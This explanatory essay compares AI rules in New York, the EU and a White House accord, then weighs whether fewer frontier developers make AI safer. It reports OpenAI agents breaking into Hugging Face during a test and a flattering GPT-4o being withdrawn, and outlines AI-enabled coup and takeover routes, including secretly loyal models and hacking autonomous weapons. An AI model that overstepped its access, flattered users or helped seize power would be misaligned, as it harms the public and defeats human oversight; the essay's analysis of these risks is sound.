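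A federal law with strong duties would address both sides' main concerns. The FRONTIER Act's definition of an incident is already better than New York's. But a federal floor, which states could exceed, would leave some differences between state laws and could be hard to apply. If the federal law covered more kinds of incident but allowed 15 days to report them, while New York covered fewer but allowed only three, neither would be more protective in every respect. Courts would have to compare the laws provision by provision, and companies would have to comply with both in the meantime.

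### Different rules in different places

The European Union's AI Act imposes strict duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications. Most of these duties were due to apply in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had delayed them until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. Companies that sell hiring software in Europe have more than an extra year to prepare, while OpenAI and Anthropic must meet New York's requirements from January 2027.

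The delay mainly helps companies that build or sell applications. It doesn't make Europe the more permissive place for frontier developers, because the AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of New York's threshold.

Moving an office would not help a developer avoid either law. The RAISE Act covers models that anyone develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York, so a developer would have to keep its model out of the state. No developer appears to have announced such a withdrawal. They have little reason to, since the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, according to the legislature's findings. Companies vary their products between places when a rule affects revenue. Meta, for example, excluded the European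 Union when it began targeting ads based on chatbot conversations, though privacy law is a more likely reason than the AI Act.

### Different rules for large and small companies

Under the June text, a company's spending on compute determined whether it had to comply. A start-up that had raised $2 billion and spent $300 million training a frontier model, but had no revenue yet, would have had the same duties as OpenAI. Under the final version, that start-up only has to report critical incidents and publish a basic description of the model, without a risk assessment. If it fails to do so, the attorney general cannot seek the law's main civil penalties, which apply only to developers above the revenue threshold.

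A revenue threshold protects companies that cannot afford a compliance department. But a model's danger does not depend on its developer's annual revenue, and a company that can pay to train a dangerous model can probably afford to write a safety framework.

In another respect, the final version covers more. A developer as efficient as DeepSeek was with V3 would spend roughly $170 million on 10^26 operations. If chips continue to offer 30% more performance per dollar each year, that cost would fall to $100 million in about two years, and the cost test in the June text would begin to exempt models that the final version still covers. However, the final version no longer mentions distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. A distilled model could have many of the large model's abilities but take far fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

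Developers could respond by stopping just short of a threshold. Outsiders would find this hard to detect because companies often do not publish how much compute they used. DeepSeek's V3 stayed far below the threshold, but this was not a response to New York's bill, which did not exist when DeepSeek trained the model.

### Different rules for civilian and military use

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. The Act restricts police use of software that identifies people in a crowd from video, but it does not apply to an army that uses the same software only for military purposes. It would apply if the army later lent the software to the police. The usual justification for the exclusion is that defence is the responsibility of the EU's member states and that international law governs the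 conduct of war.

New York's law makes a narrower exception, excluding the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. The Act therefore does not require a developer to assess whether the Pentagon's lawful use of its model could kill large numbers of people, though the developer must assess whether the same model could help a terrorist.

Developers change their products for military customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, but Anthropic did so for agencies in the United States, where the European exclusion in Article 2(3) does not apply. There is no good evidence that the exclusion has drawn developers towards military work. It leaves limits on military use to other laws and to contracts like the one the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed.

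### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

The accord goes further on audits than New York's RAISE Act, which requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators but doesn't require it to hire any. Only the Illinois law, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, requires independent audits. The six companies' boards could learn more about safety from a careful audit of all six than from many of the documents that New York will collect.

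If an auditor found that a developer had ignored its own controls, the government would have no power under the accord to penalise it. In New York the attorney general could sue, but the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, so the legal advantage is smaller than it sounds. The duty to publish matters more, because customers, investors and researchers can compare a public framework with what the company later does.

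The accord also binds only the companies that signed it, for as long as they choose. Any signatory could abandon its audits for the same reason Anthropic gave when it dropped its pledge to pause. A developer cannot withdraw from the RAISE Act, but Congress could override it.

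## Whether fewer, larger developers make AI safer

The world might be safer with only a few frontier developers, because a handful of companies are easier to supervise than hundreds. New York, for example, applies its strictest AI rules to only a handful. But whoever controls the most capable AI systems may gain power that nobody can take back. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts both racing and concentrated power among the dangers of AI, and measures against one can make the other worse.

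### The case for a few developers

Inspectors can study the training runs of three companies more closely than those of thirty. A few companies can also coordinate more easily than many. Suppose each developer has a 95% chance of keeping to an agreed pause, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them keep to it is 0.95³, or 86%, with three developers, but 36% with twenty. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams also take fewer precautions when there are more of them.

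Safety work takes a smaller share of a large company's revenue, because testing a model costs about the same however many people use it. If thorough testing costs $100 million, five developers that each earn $1 billion would each spend 10% of their revenue on it, while a single developer that earns $5 billion would spend 2%. Competition also pushes prices down towards the cost of running a model, which leaves less money for testing.

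However, a large profit lets a company pay for safety but doesn't give it a reason to. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users within days because users complained, and complaints matter less to a company whose users have no alternative.

The effect on safety also depends on how the industry becomes concentrated. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho suggests in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) that the US government may pick winners and restrict competition, partly to keep ahead of China. Two national champions with military backing might race harder than ten companies competing only for customers.

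### The case against it

A fault in a widely used system can affect everyone who relies on it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. If a few AI models did most of the world's office work, a flaw in one of them could cause similar disruption. A large developer may find more flaws before release, so concentration could lead to fewer failures but larger ones.

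Fewer developers also means fewer people who can check claims about safety. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results, but a monopolist would have no equal to test its models. Universities are a weak substitute. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* warns that researchers who depend on cloud credits may choose topics that suit the cloud companies' platforms. The article considers people's rights most at risk when an important service is hard to replace, its provider makes decisions in secret and nobody else can review them. It does not treat size as wrong in itself.

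Courts and competition authorities can correct ordinary market power, though slowly. Some researchers fear that AI could give a few people, or AI systems themselves, control that no institution could reverse.

### Democracy without workers

Carvalho argues that European elites accepted democracy and shared wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because they feared unrest and needed factory workers. AI that matched people at mental work, combined with capable robots, would end their need for workers. Elites could then stop paying for public schools and health care, and would have no reason to support a basic income. AI surveillance would also make it easier to suppress protest. A family that owned a car factory might convert it to make robots that grow its food and clean its houses. The family would then buy and sell much less, so the government would have less to tax.

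Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. Market concentration would make it worse, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Even if AI were cheap enough for anyone to run, employers would no longer need workers, so workers could gain nothing by striking. Breaking up the largest developers would therefore not remove the danger.

The weakest step in Carvalho's argument is from losing economic power to losing political power. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments support them because they vote, and Carvalho thinks the welfare state is politically impossible to dismantle. Oil-rich countries are closer to his scenario, because their governments can rely on oil revenue instead of taxing workers. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, while Saudi Arabia has never been one. This suggests that established democracies can survive such a change,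 although even Norway still needs most of its people to work.

In 2023, Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, whose history of technology Carvalho discusses, expected AI to lower many people's wages but not to cause mass unemployment. They based this on AI's limited progress at the time, so their forecast is less reassuring now.

One of Carvalho's remedies is to choose some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose members of its councils. Randomly chosen citizens might represent the public better than politicians who need the AI industry's money. But this would help only as long as the legislature could still make the industry obey its laws.

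### AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe a faster and more deliberate route to extreme power. A coup normally needs the help of many people, and soldiers or officials can refuse, but AI systems that could do their work might not. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey only him. An insider at a developer could secretly train models to be loyal to one person before other organisations start using them. A few people could also keep exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy or hacking. This last route is easier when few companies can build such systems.

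*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this argument to Anthropic's Mythos, which is especially good at finding software vulnerabilities. Once armies rely on autonomous weapons, a group with advanced enough hacking tools might attack many of these weapons at once. During a constitutional crisis, the group could disable some and take over others, and so end democratic government.

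The most doubtful step is getting from better AI to control of a country. The plotters would need a large lead and would have to hide their plans until they acted. To seize power by hacking, they would also need armies to have deployed many autonomous weapons that they could break into. Large leads have been rare among published models. Epoch AI estimates that even Chinese developers, with far fewer chips, trailed American ones by only seven months on average. But a company could keep a much better model for its own use, and public comparisons would not include it.

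Davidson and colleagues want developers to share powerful capabilities with several independent groups, so that none has exclusive access. This would make a coup harder but give more people access to dangerous systems. People also disagree about how a human coup would affect the risk of AI systems seizing power for themselves. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that the plotters would make an AI takeover much easier, because they would have to trust the AI with power and could hardly ask other people to keep it under control. If so, measures that prevent human coups could also reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

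### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose power without anyone seizing it. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function, the paper argues. About 60% of US output goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of output, so businesses need people as both workers and customers. If AI can do the work and make decisions better than people, companies that keep people in charge will lose to those that don't. Companies would also use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion in favour of more automation. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

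People could lose influence without becoming poorer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60 of them in wages. AI then triples output to 300, but wages fall to 30. If the government taxed the other 270 units at about 11% and paid the revenue to people, their income would return to 60. They could buy as much as before, but their share of output would have fallen from 60% to 20%, and half their income would depend on the government continuing to pay it. Kulveit and colleagues call such a loss of influence relative disempowerment. They also consider absolute disempowerment, in which people cannot afford basic necessities because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy.

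Competition drives this process, so more developers would not prevent it and might speed it up. A monopolist that charged high prices could slow it down.

The least convincing part of the argument is that people would see their influence shrinking and fail to stop it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes disempowerment worse and say too little about organised resistance. His examples of resistance include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters, who demanded protection from AI in their 2023 strike. He also thinks a uniform, worldwide loss of influence is unlikely, because he doubts that AI will spread in the same way everywhere. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party controls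 its AI industry more tightly.

This reply is only partly convincing. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect those who resist automation to eventually lose to those who don't. The Luddites failed to stop the machines, and the screenwriters had influence because studios needed them. If AI could write equally good scripts, a strike would be much less effective. Jedlička himself thinks that people whose jobs depend on the AI industry could come into conflict with people it has displaced, and that the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause major social upheaval.

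### The view that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to change society much more slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that it will spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work before they can benefit. They also expect people to stay in control of AI, partly because organisations are cautious about using it where mistakes are dangerous.

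Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting capable models to a few companies. A model asked to write a persuasive email often cannot tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so they think defences outside the model, such as email filters, are often more useful than training the model to refuse. Depending on a few approved models would also create single points of failure. They would rather build resilience, society's ability to prevent harm from spreading and to recover from it. For example, wide access to AI lets defenders use it to find and fix flaws in their own software.

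Falling prices support part of this view. According to Stanford University's AI Index, the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. No developer could charge a monopoly price for such a model, because its customers would switch to another. Carvalho thought cheap, capable AI had become more likely after DeepSeek released R1. But he warned that power could then move to companies that sell applications, just as Google and Amazon profited more from the internet than the companies that supplied its equipment.

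However, the newest capabilities remain dangerous even as older ones get cheaper. A company with a new hacking capability could do great damage in the months before others caught up. Slow adoption also does little to prevent accidents during development. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the pace of customer adoption made no difference. Widespread access therefore protects better against one company's dominance than against an accident or attack that needs only one capable system.

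### Competition among models that share chips and clouds

Customers who can choose between models have some influence over developers' decisions, such as what they charge, which uses they permit and what they do with people's data. The Pentagon could replace Claude because other capable models were available. But having a choice of models protects customers much less if the supply of computing power fails, because competing models may run in the same clouds or on the same maker's chips.

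Suppose a hospital uses two models, and each is unavailable on 1% of days for unrelated reasons. Both would be unavailable on the same day about once in 10,000 days. But if both run on the same cloud, which fails on 0.5% of days, the hospital will have neither model on about one day in 200. The hospital would need two clouds as well as two models to get most of the benefit of a backup.

Companies that control chips and cloud services can also decide who gets scarce computing capacity. Carvalho fears that US AI companies could stop AI work in another country by withdrawing access, which would have an effect like a national strike. If the models run in rented data centres, the owners of those centres could also cut off access.

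Concentrated computing power could make safety rules easier to enforce. A government could check whether developers were keeping to a pause by inspecting a few large data-centre owners, even if dozens of developers rented from them. Developers could therefore keep competing under common supervision. But a government with the power to stop unsafe training runs could also use it against companies it dislikes, so courts would need to be able to review its decisions.

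### Remedies and their risks

No number of developers is best for every risk. Having fewer may reduce racing and having more may make a coup harder, but the number matters much less if AI displaces workers everywhere. The proposed remedies differ in the same way:

| Remedy | Risk it addresses | Risk it may raise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separating cloud and model ownership | Cloud companies favour their own models | Developers have less money for safety |
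| Public compute | Outsiders cannot check developers' claims | More developers join the race |
| Collective bargaining over data | Developers keep most of the value of other people's work | Only large developers can afford the data |
| Licensing a few inspected developers | Racing and careless releases | A few companies and officials gain lasting control |

Barring companies from owning both cloud services and AI models would stop a company like Google from supplying computing power to developers that compete with its own models. The US Congress imposed a similar rule in 1906, when it barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. But Google's other businesses help pay for Google DeepMind, which would otherwise have to raise money from investors as Anthropic does. Separation would also not change the total supply of chips.

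Authorities would need to look beyond market shares to find out who controls which companies. In an example from Carvalho, an investor with 51% of a $100 billion company uses it to buy 51% of ten companies worth $10 billion each. Each of those buys 51% of ten companies worth $1 billion each. The investor controls companies worth $300 billion but has a claim on only about $90 billion of their value (51% of the first $100 billion, 26% of the second and 13% of the third). If the companies are in different industries, their market shares may show little of this control.

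Public compute programmes range from research machines to planned industrial sites. Denmark's Gefion supercomputer, which Carvalho cites as an example of national investment in AI, has 1,528 H100 chips. That is less than a thousandth of OpenAI's estimated compute at the end of 2025. Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips of similar speed. It could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about three weeks, which makes it large enough for serious research, but it is too small to reproduce the newest frontier models.

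The European Commission set out a much larger programme in April 2025, with €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 advanced chips each. Five gigafactories using only Nvidia B200s would provide about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much computing power as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The gigafactories could let outsiders check more of the developers' claims, but could also help new companies compete with them. Europe would still depend on foreign chipmakers.

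Collective bargaining would give people who produce information more influence over developers. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) point out in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Companies that can collect and process huge amounts of it then keep most of its value. Journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users could form organisations to negotiate payment and limits on how developers use their work. Governments might have to exempt these organisations from some competition rules, because joint negotiation could otherwise count as price fixing.

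This remains a proposal, but a legal settlement gives some idea of the sums involved. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The total is less than 5% of what Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026, but it would be three years' revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year. If every developer had to pay a similar price for data, the largest would gain an advantage. Charging each developer a percentage of its revenue would reduce this problem.

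Licensing is the most direct way to limit racing between developers. In May 2023 Altman suggested to the US Senate that a government agency should license the most capable models. A regulator could refuse to license unsafe models and could inspect every licensed company. But if it issued only a few licences, it would protect the holders from new competitors, and officials could demand favours in return.

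China already makes providers of many public generative AI services register with the authorities, which had listed 302 services by the end of 2024. The rules also require these services to uphold "core socialist values", so a system for approving AI can be used for censorship. It would be safer to license any developer that met published safety conditions and let applicants appeal to a court. This would keep much of the benefit of inspection, but coordination would become harder as more developers were licensed.
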